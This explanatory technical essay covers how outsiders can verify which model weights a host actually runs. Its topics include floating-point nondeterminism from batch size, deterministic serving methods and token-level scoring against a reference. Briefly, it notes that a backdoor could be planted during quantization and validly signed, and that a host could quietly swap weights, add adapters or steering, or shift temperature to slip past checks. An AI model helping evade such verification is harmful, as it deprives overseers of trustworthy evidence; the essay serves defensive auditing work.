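People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Developers typically sign the full-precision weights, and somebody else then publishes a quantized version that fits on an ordinary computer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized files in one popular format on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model files. They checked whether the recorded inputs were enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes. They were not enough for any of the 198, because neither the files nor their descriptions fully stated the environment in which the publisher had built the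 quantizing program.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files whose publisher had disclosed more than usual. The published information was enough to recreate only one. They succeeded with seven after working out two missing details. One was the number format the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The publisher could have disclosed both in a few lines.

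Liu and Tsai argue that a signature from the person who quantized the model proves who published the file, but not that the file came faithfully from the original weights. Someone who planted a backdoor during quantization could sign the result just as validly.

A matching file hash also doesn't show that the file produced a particular reply. Aneralabs, a firm that finances companies hosting AI models, points out in its newsletter that a host can publish the hash of its weights and use different weights to answer a given request. Sharif states in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version. Tying a hash to a running server requires additional mechanisms, such as hardware that reports what it has loaded.

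A host can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weight files. It can add a sentence to the system prompt, or load an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights produced by fine-tuning that the server applies on top of the original ones. It can also steer the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal values during each forward pass, which might make replies more cheerful or more inclined to recommend the bank's own products. The hash of the weights matches in all three cases. Cesarano and Monperrus note that adapters and prompts depend on the particular model they were made for, yet no standard tool records or enforces these dependencies. If the manifest lists every approved addition, the verifier can confirm that those additions are intact, but not that the host has added nothing else.

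Finally, the weights in memory can change after the check. Computer scientists at the University of Toronto showed that altering a single bit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) can ruin a model. The university's article *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with ‘catastrophic’ effects* reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. The file on disk does not change, so its hash stays the same.

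That result is close to a worst case, and most random errors do far less damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), Huang, Di and Li flipped one randomly placed bit per run in three open-weight language models across 13 tasks. The largest accuracy losses they highlighted were 4.25% on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% on mathematics and coding. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when the error occurred during the computation of the first token. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, but the Toronto group found that it slows machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), some cloud providers leave it off by default because of its costs.

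### Why the order of addition matters

Even for files, different bytes do not always mean a different model. On one type of processor, two of the files that Liu and Tsai recreated differed from the published versions only in how they encoded blocks of zeros, so the hashes did not match even though the numbers were identical. Harmless differences of this kind are normal in model outputs because of how computers round.

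Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Every addition can introduce a small rounding error like this, and the size of the total error depends on the order of the additions.

An extreme example comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company in September 2025. It uses the numbers 0.1 and 1e20, which is 1 followed by twenty zeros:

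- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0.
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the numbers that a computer can store near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 gives 1e20 again. As a result, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1 because the two large numbers cancel first. The two expressions are equal on paper.

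The numbers inside a language model are less extreme, but their format is much coarser. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), which uses only 16 bits per number. Just above 1, BF16 values are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078 because it is slightly closer to that than to 1. If the computer starts with 1 + 0.0016, the sum rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

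### How other people's requests change the sum

Each logit comes from long chains of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU divides this work among many processing units, called cores. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, and each core can add up whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition.

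This is why a request's logits can change with the size of the batch. Thinking Machines uses the term "batch invariance" for the property of giving the same results at any batch size, which is missing here. The server may process a mortgage question from the bank's customer almost alone at three in the morning, but together with a hundred other requests at noon. The customer can't control the batch size and doesn't know what it is.

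Thinking Machines disputes the explanation many engineers give, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. But when researchers at Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same bits each time, although many cores were working at once. When they multiplied one row of a matrix alone, and then the same row together with 2,047 others, the results for that row differed. They add that the forward pass of a typical language model contains no operation in which the order of arrival matters. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit Thinking Machines' explanation too, since they varied the batch size and the hardware.

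This helps verification, because a verifier can record a batch size but could hardly record the order in which thousands of threads finished. Karvonen and colleagues also list the type of GPU, the version of its software, and the routines that the server selects as causes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch.

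### From a rounding error to a different reply

Most rounding differences don't change the output text. At a temperature of 0, a tiny error matters only if the two highest logits are almost tied. In the mortgage example, "199" had a logit of 5.0 and "200" had 4.1, and rounding would be very unlikely to close that gap. The aneralabs newsletter gives a closer, hypothetical example in which "yes" scores 12.031 and "no" scores 12.028. After many low-precision operations, the scores might come out as 12.02 and 12.03, which would change the answer from "yes" to "no".

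Yuan and colleagues recorded a model answering the same question under two hardware settings. The two answers were identical up to a certain point. There, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it output "know". The other run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it output "have". From then on, the two runs computed each token from different preceding text.

Fixing the seed does not prevent this at higher temperatures, because two tokens can also be nearly tied after the random draws are added to their logits. A rounding error in the logits can then reverse their order even when the draws are identical.

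To measure how often replies diverge, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next token began Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both correct. Later near-ties split the replies further.

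The most common reply appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 runs. If a verifier had stored its hash as the reference, the gate would have rejected the other 922 runs, even though they were honest. Comparing one run with another works no better, since two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

The team then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the variation. In ordinary service, batch size varies with server load, and Thinking Machines considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying replies at temperature 0.

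### What a mismatch leaves open

A hash doesn't show how much two outputs differ. Suppose the reference reply gives the monthly payment as "$1,199.10". A reply of "$1199.10", without the comma, has a completely different hash, and so does "$9,199.10" or a page of stray Thai characters. This sensitivity to any change is useful for files, where any change is suspicious. For replies, it means that the gate treats a missing comma, a serious error and a substituted model the same.

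A hardware error can change the text of a model's output without changing the answer it gives. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) took 43 medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and flipped single bits during the computation. Flips in the highest-order bits changed the text in 84.9% of trials but the chosen answer in only 5.8%. A check that compared hashes of the full text would have raised an alarm in most of these trials, and in the great majority of those alarms the answer would still have been right. The alarms would have correctly detected a hardware error, but they would have been weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

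Yuan and colleagues measured how ordinary variation in hardware and batch size affects benchmark scores. They ran four models at a temperature of 0 under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B running in BF16 gave replies that diverged across settings for more than 90% of the problems, so the hashes of those replies would have differed too. Its accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the settings.

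On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. This is partly because the test is so short that one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The model also writes long chains of reasoning, which leave more room for an early difference to grow. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points. If an evaluator stores the reasoning model's score from a single run as a reference, a later run could score nine points lower even though the model has not changed.

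Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues also tested the reasoning model with random sampling, under six settings. The standard deviation on AIME'24 was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs per setting and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. With FP32 arithmetic at a temperature of 0, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared and only 2.2% of replies on MATH500 diverged. However, FP32 doubles the memory and time the model needs.

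A verifier could hash something other than the text of the reply. Hashing the logits would produce even fewer matches, because their last digits can differ even when the text is the same. Hashing only the dollar amount in the reply would produce many more matches, but it would check the answer and reveal little about how the computation was run.

Hashes of outputs work well when the verifier only wants to ensure that a record isn't changed later. In the treaty scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, an operator whose record is challenged has to produce exactly the bytes that crossed the data centre's cables, because an edited version won't match the stored hash. Rounding doesn't matter here, because the operator retrieves the reply from storage instead of recomputing it.

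## Making a model's computation repeat bit for bit

A verifier who recomputes a reply can check it by comparing hashes only if the new run matches the original bit for bit. Whether a server can achieve this depends on why its runs differ. Some operations vary by chance, and no record of the run will make them repeat. Others vary only when the conditions of the run change.

### Chance and conditions

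When several GPU cores share a long sum, the GPU has to combine their partial totals. In an atomic addition, each core adds its partial total to a shared memory location as soon as that total is ready. The hardware ensures that no total is lost, but it doesn't fix the order in which the totals arrive. With the three numbers from the earlier BF16 example, the result would be 1.0078 if the 1 arrived last and 1 if it arrived first. The order depends on factors such as clock speed, temperature and the state of the memory caches, so it can change between two runs of the same program on the same machine.

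The software can also fix the order in advance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that the order is then determined by the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the version of the software library. The result is the same every time for a given batch size, but changing the batch size changes the shapes and can therefore change the result. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), notes that this dependence on batch size affects servers running on ordinary processors (CPUs) or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, as well as those running on GPUs.

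Thinking Machines had found no atomic additions in a typical forward pass. Cankaya tested models from five families in several number formats and found an exception in some models with integer weights. A server that stores weights as integers has to convert them back to floating-point numbers as it multiplies, a step called dequantization. With one quantized version of Qwen3-8B, repeated runs on vLLM matched exactly as long as vLLM used its Marlin routine. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM used a routine with atomic additions instead, and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. Repeated runs of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking also differed because of its dequantization. Cankaya considers such routines rare in modern serving software. Still, the Qwen weights were the same with Marlin on or off, so a verifier could not tell from a specification that lists only the model file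 whether the computation can repeat.

The sampler also has to make the same draws on every run. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the standard sampling routine in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does not give repeatable draws when a server batches requests. SGLang, an open-source serving program like vLLM, added a routine that computes each draw from the request's own seed, regardless of the other requests in the batch.

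### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, like the ones Thinking Machines used to make its 1,000 replies identical. vLLM and SGLang now offer modes based on this idea.

Replacing the routines is not always enough, because the result can also depend on which tokens the server processes together. SGLang's attention routine, which combines information from different positions in the text, works in blocks of 2,048 tokens. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive and the server can process 8,192 tokens in a pass. It would normally process the whole first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt's second block after 144 tokens. The position of the cut depends on the length of the first prompt, so one customer's prompt could change another customer's logits. In its deterministic mode, SGLang stops at the end of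 a block and leaves the next block whole for a later pass.

LMSYS checked the deterministic mode in 50 trials with Qwen3-8B under varying batches. Ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and that mode always produced just one.

Making the computation repeat bit for bit slows it down, partly because the Thinking Machines routine for matrix multiplication never splits a sum among idle cores. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured that routine at up to 194 trillion operations per second, 63% less than the 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library.

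Reports differ on how much this slowed the whole server in Thinking Machines' first tests. LMSYS cites a slowdown of 61.5% and Cankaya a throughput loss of about 20%, both from the same Thinking Machines article. Converting the units doesn't close the gap, since taking 61.5% longer means producing 38% fewer tokens per second. The two figures probably come from different tests.

Later figures for SGLang are more consistent. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that the deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of its three attention routines, which cuts throughput by about 26%. Gond and colleagues measured losses of 24% to 36%. They also found that one request for repeatable output can slow the other requests running alongside it, because all of them have to use the slower routines. The server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running, but only 415 when one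 of the 11 needed repeatable output.

The newest routines may add much less overhead. Cankaya cites the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes the overhead of its batch-invariant routines as minimal overall and negligible for decoding. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vosti* that DeepSeek wrote two attention routines for decoding, one for a busy GPU and one that spreads a request over more cores when some would be idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bit of the output. However, DeepSeek could tailor these routines to its own model, and programs that serve many models still have higher overhead. In September 2026 Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a simulation of long working sessions.

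Fixing the order of operations also doesn't make results match across different types of GPU. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a blockchain company's service whose matrix routines reach 95 to 98% of the standard library's throughput on NVIDIA's H100 and related GPUs. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, and all the hashes matched. None matched between an H100 and the older A100, because the logits differed by about one part in ten million, which was enough to change every hash. During testing, they also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and now require operators to turn on error correction.

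### Checking the reply while the server writes it

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the fast routines and corrects their results afterwards. They observed that rounding rarely changes the next token, and that most GPU routines add in the same order whenever their input has the same shape. The server first generates part of the reply in the ordinary way, batched with whatever else is running. It then runs those tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. The user receives only tokens that this second pass has confirmed or supplied.

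Suppose the confirmed reply so far is "The", and ordinary decoding adds "monthly", "payment" and "is". The second pass takes all four words and picks a next word after each. If it also picks "monthly", "payment" and "is", the server keeps them, along with the word the pass picked after "is". If it picks "monthly" and then "cost", the server keeps "monthly cost", discards "payment is" and continues from there. Every pass adds at least one confirmed word, so decoding can't stall. The server also replaces the intermediate results it stored during decoding with those from the second pass, because small differences in them could alter a later word.

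In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the replies needed no correction. Checking longer stretches is more efficient per token, but an early mismatch wastes more work. Recomputation added about 7% to the work with stretches of 32 tokens and 46% with stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

Only requests marked as needing repeatable output go through the second pass. With one request in 11 marked, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in ordinary serving. With every request marked, LLM-42 still outperformed SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. In the prototype, however, each check briefly pauses every request on the server. The server also cannot reuse stored results between the turns of a conversation, because prefill and decoding add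 numbers in different orders.

Marking individual requests suits an operator testing its own system, but it works less well for a customer who distrusts the host, because the mark shows the host which replies someone may later check. Such a customer would want repeatability guaranteed for every request.

### Recording the conditions

An operator can also leave its server alone and record the conditions of each run. Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Apart from the dequantization routines with atomic additions, repeated runs matched exactly when the following were the same:

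- the type of GPU;
- the weights, in the number format that the server used;
- the way the operator had divided the model among GPUs, which may differ between prefill and decoding;
- the versions of the software, and any custom routines;
- the batch size in each forward pass.

Most of these rarely change while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but the operator can record it as one whole number per pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decoding, the operator also has to record whether each request was in prefill or decoding and how long its text was.

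The results did not depend on the individual chip. A100s from two rental companies gave identical results, and the H100's results matched those of the newer H200, which shares its design. A minor update to NVIDIA's software did not change the A100's results. A larger update, from version 11.8 to version 12.1, changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

Replaying a request need not expose other customers' text. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. A verifier could therefore replay the bank's mortgage question with filler text in place of the other requests. This may not work for every model. Qin and colleagues note that some mixture-of-experts designs cap the number of tokens each sub-network accepts, in which case one customer's text can affect how the model processes another's.

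Storing all of a run's internal values would take far too much space. Cankaya suggests hashing a small set from deep in the network, such as the last layer's values at the last token of a long text. These values depend on almost everything the model computed earlier, so the verifier can repeat the run and compare one hash.

Exact replay could also expose hidden work. Suppose a data centre declares batches of eight requests but adds a ninth for an undeclared project. A replay with eight may give different bits. An approximate comparison would probably miss the extra request. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, changing the batch size made no more difference than changing the GPU did by itself.

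Even exact replay can miss the extra request. In decoding, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five occasionally gave the same bits, and in prefill, batch size stopped affecting the bits for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An engineer trying to fix a bug would choose batch-invariant routines, but these would remove all the differences that can reveal the extra request. Cankaya therefore suggests that a government might require routines that are *not* invariant to whatever it wants to monitor.

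### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Replay normally requires the same type of GPU. A verifier who doesn't have one can imitate its arithmetic in software on a CPU, but this requires knowing exactly how the GPU rounds, which NVIDIA only partly discloses.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rules GPUs follow in matrix multiplication by giving them chosen numbers. In one test, the GPU added three products: 1, −1 and a tiny number. The researchers made the tiny number smaller until it vanished from the total. On NVIDIA's Ampere design, which includes the A100, the smallest number to survive was 2⁻²⁴. When they tried 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, the GPU returned exactly 2⁻²⁴, so it had cut off the excess instead of rounding to the nearest value.

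Other tests revealed the order of addition. An Ampere GPU works on small blocks of each matrix. For each entry of the result, it adds the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The H100, which uses the Hopper design, adds all sixteen to the running total in one step and keeps one more bit of precision. A program following these rules matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random block multiplications the researchers tried.

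The program is slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At 50 seconds per multiplication, putting a 4,096-token prompt through the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model would take about six and a half hours. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can accept slow checks because each computation needs to be checked only once. They have not yet built their rules into a complete model.

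Cankaya's emulator covers more of the model. Most language models alternate attention blocks with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and the emulator imitates both for the small model Qwen3-4B. It also has to copy many quirks outside matrix multiplication. For example, GPUs compute exponentials with a fast approximation that can differ slightly from the correctly rounded answer. To copy this approximation, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the hardware and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

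The emulated feed-forward block matched four types of GPU (A100, H100, L40 and L40S) bit for bit. The emulated attention block matched in all 71 million values compared for a 4,000-token text. The evidence for whole models is thinner, because Cankaya reports a match for the complete forward pass only on the A100 and for short texts. On the H100, with a 100-token text, 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary routine that the emulator doesn't reproduce. The emulator also doesn't yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models.

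### Using whole numbers

Computers add whole numbers exactly if the total fits in the available space, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, presents tritify, a program that runs the entire forward pass in integers. It converts each weight to a whole number between −265,720 and 265,720, with a shared scale, and looks up functions such as the exponential in precomputed tables.

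Karim ran a 512-token text through Qwen2.5-0.5B on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor, which use different instruction sets. The logits had the same SHA-256 hash on both. In a larger test, he divided GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, among three machines and asked it for the capital of France. The hashes matched those from a single machine at all 46 layers.

That seven-token answer took more than ten minutes. Karim, whose company sells services based on tritify, does not claim that tritify is faster than ordinary floating-point software. The integer version also doesn't reproduce the original floating-point model exactly. On the 512-token text, the two versions differed in their most likely next token at three positions. Running the integer version therefore can't prove that a host has kept a promise to run the original model, and the integer version needs its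 own approval.

Batching can also change tritify's results through the scale it chooses for the model's internal values. At each step, tritify sets this scale from the largest value present, so a larger value in another request can change how every request's numbers are rounded. Splitting the work differently between prefill and decoding can have the same effect. Choosing a separate scale for each token would solve this. Karim credits another program, Barry's DetLLM, with achieving that for one small model, whose logits had the same hash on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and on CPUs from AMD, Intel and Apple. For tritify itself, Karim has so far shown agreement between a GPU and a CPU only for a single matrix multiplication.

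### Defining repeatability and proving it

Besides varying its batches, a server may cut a long prompt into chunks of different sizes or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. It may also process the same token during decoding in one run and during prefill in another. Qin and colleagues argue that none of this should affect the logits, and they turn that requirement into a definition.

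One definition of a deterministic system holds the model and deployment fixed. Any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must then receive bit-identical logits and the same tokens at every position both runs reach, even if one run stops earlier. The definition covers only the server's output, so engineers can organise the server's internal work however they like.

Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention routines, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. For each model, they compared 784 pairs of logits on an H200 GPU. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched on every pair. The other, SGLang with Triton, matched on batches and chunks but on only 3 of the 384 pairs comparing prefill with decoding. On Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, all four configurations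 had mismatches in every category. The table shows how many pairs matched. Vosti is the server that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition.

| Configuration on Gemma3-4B | Different batches (of 296) | Different chunks (of 90) | Prefill against decoding (of 384) | Reused results (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
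| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Some of the mismatches come from attention layers in which each token attends only to a limited window of recent text. FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to enforce the window, and the result changes how it divides the work. One customer's long document can therefore alter the logits for another's short question, even if the number of requests stays the same. For such models, a replay record probably needs the lengths of the other texts as well as the batch size.

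Qin and colleagues stress that these mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since a mode may be good enough for its intended use. Whether prefill and decoding match still matters to an outside verifier, because the way to check a finished reply that takes the least compute is to run it through the model as one long prefill. If prefill and decoding give different bits, the logits from that check won't have the same hash as the originals, even if the host is honest.

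Vosti avoids these differences by choosing its GPU routines once, when it starts, and keeping them whatever the load. If it has no verified settings for an operation, it does not run, instead of using unverified ones. Before reusing stored results, it checks that the earlier text matches token for token, so that it doesn't reuse results from a different text with the same hash.

The proof that Vosti meets the definition has two layers. The upper layer covers the software that schedules requests and manages stored results. Qin and colleagues wrote this software in Rust and used Verus, a tool for checking proofs about Rust programs, to show that each request's logits depend only on its own tokens. The main part of this proof shows that every stored result equals what the server would get by recomputing it. If that is true before a step of the server's work, it is still true afterwards, however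 the server mixes, pauses or removes requests.

This argument depends on each GPU routine giving a request the same result in any batch, which the lower layer proves. For matrix multiplication, it compares a token's row in a batch of any size with the same row processed alone. An automatic solver called Z3 checks that both computations use the same numbers and perform the same operations in the same order, so that every rounding step is also the same. The proof for attention is longer, because a batch may contain extra blocks of text that one request must ignore. It shows that these blocks leave that request's running totals unchanged.

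Like any such proof, the one by Qin and colleagues relies on unchecked assumptions. It assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the tool that translates routines for the solver work correctly. It also assumes that certain values in the attention computation are finite, which Vosti does not check while it runs. Actual runs are therefore useful evidence too, and Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

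Vosti decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It is slower at prefill. In the simulated working sessions, it was slower overall than SGLang's deterministic mode and than either program's ordinary mode. It currently runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve most of the largest models. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different GPU type or compiler version.

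Even a perfect guarantee of this kind does not show that the server runs the model correctly. Qin and colleagues give the example of a server that returns zero for every logit and the same token every time, which fully satisfies their definition. A less obvious fault, such as Anthropic's sampling bug, could also repeat in every replay if the verifier used the same software.

### When a hash comparison is valid

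In every row of the table below, the original run and the repeat need the same weights, input, sampling settings and seed. Except where noted, they also need the same type of GPU and the same software.

| Option | Main cost | When a plain hash comparison is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving without a record of batch sizes | None | Not reliably, because honest runs often diverge in long replies |
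| Batch-invariant modes | About a quarter to a third of throughput in SGLang, with much less reported for DeepSeek-V4 | If tests of that model and attention routine show no mismatches under the changes that the replay involves |
| LLM-42 | About 2% of throughput with one marked request in 11, and more as the share rises | For the text of marked requests, if the second run also uses LLM-42 |
| Recording the conditions and replaying | Almost nothing for the host, but the verifier needs the same type of GPU | For text, logits or internal values, if the record is complete and no routine uses atomic additions |
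| Emulating the GPU on a CPU | Very slow checks | Where the emulator covers every routine: matrix products for Hawkeye, and one small model on short texts for Cankaya |
| Integer arithmetic (tritify) | Low speed and a slightly different model | Across different types of CPU, if the batch and the split between prefill and decoding are the same |
| Vosti | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in long sessions, and limited to one GPU | For text or logits on supported models, whatever the batches, chunks or reused results |

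## Comparing outputs within a tolerance

A bank checking its host's replies may use A100 processors while the host uses H200s, or different serving software. When the bank replays a request, its logits will then rarely match the host's bit for bit, even if the host is honest. The bank can instead accept differences within a tolerance, a range small enough to be harmless numerical variation. To set the tolerance, the bank has to choose what to measure and find out how much honest runs differ on that measure.

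Comparing the finished texts works poorly, because a single near-tie between possible next tokens can make the replies diverge even when the host is honest. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with DiFR ("divergence from reference"), published in November 2025. Their main version, Token-DiFR, requires nothing from the host beyond the reply and an agreed specification.

### Scoring a reply token by token

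Token-DiFR works as follows:

1. The host and the verifier agree on a specification, including the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The host generates the reply in the ordinary way.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass, which gives it the logits at every position.
4. At each position, the verifier recreates the random draws from the seed, works out which token it would have picked, and scores the token in the reply against that choice.
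5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

In the third step, the trusted copy always takes the host's earlier tokens as input, rather than the ones the verifier would have picked, so a difference at one position doesn't carry over to the next.

The score comes from the Gumbel-Max formula, in which the sampler picks the token whose logit and scaled random draw give the highest sum, *z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ. The score is the gap between that sum and the sum for the token in the reply:

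score = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(token in the reply)

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the assistant's reply so far is "The monthly payment is $1,". The verifier's copy of the model produces these logits for three possible next tokens, and the shared seed produces these draws:

| Next token | Logit | Draw | Sum | Score if the reply contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "199" | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.03 |
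| "200" | 4.98 | 0.15 | 5.13 | 0 |
| "919" | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.13 |

The verifier would have picked "200". If the reply has "199", the score is 0.03, which a slight difference in rounding on the host's GPU could explain. If the reply has "919", the score is 3.13, far more than rounding normally produces, so the host probably used different weights, settings or draws. The score measures only whether the host followed the specification, so "199" scores slightly worse than "200" even though the correct payment starts with "$1,199".

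Sometimes a reply contains a token that the verifier's top-k or top-p setting would have discarded. The score would then be infinite, so the verifier caps it at a fixed maximum.

Sharing the seed leaves the host very little freedom. Without the seed, a verifier can still measure cross-entropy, which is how unlikely the reply's tokens are under the trusted model, but a dishonest host can adjust it. In tests with Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy averaged 0.38 for honest runs and 0.40 for a version with 4-bit weights. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose more likely tokens, and at a temperature of 0.89 the 4-bit version averaged 0.37, so a verifier relying on cross-entropy could barely tell it from the honest runs. The 4-bit version's average Token-DiFR score rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06, while honest runs stayed at 0.00.

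### Calibrating the threshold

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The verifier ran vLLM on a single H200 with 16-bit weights. Some honest runs used a different GPU, four GPUs instead of one, or Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Each faulty run had one deliberate fault, such as the wrong temperature.

In every honest run with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched the verifier's choice. At that rate, if mismatches were independent, only about one in twenty 300-token replies would match at every token. A hash comparison would reject the other nineteen, even though their average scores would still be close to zero.

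The third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, and its honest runs varied more. The averages below exclude the few tokens with infinite scores.

| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens matching the verifier's choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 100% (rounded) | 0.00 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 |
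| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 96% | 0.02 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched. At most positions, the model assigns one token such a high probability that the random draw hardly matters. A single matching token is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens.

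Karvonen and colleagues measure how well the scores separate honest from faulty runs using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty run scores worse than a randomly chosen honest batch. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.9993 with batches of 300 tokens. A stricter AUC, which considers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and rounded to 1 at 1,000. Cutting the stored intermediate results to 8 bits is a subtler change, and the verifier needed several thousand tokens to detect it as reliably.

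Mixing hardware in the baseline made a slightly raised temperature hard to detect. The main honest baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B pooled runs on A100s and H200s. Against it, the AUC for a temperature of 1.1 was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, and on the stricter measure detection was no better than guessing. In the table, the raised temperature has an average score of 0.00, below the 0.02 of an honest run on an A100, so a threshold loose enough to accept the A100 run also accepts the wrong temperature. When the verifier and the host used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

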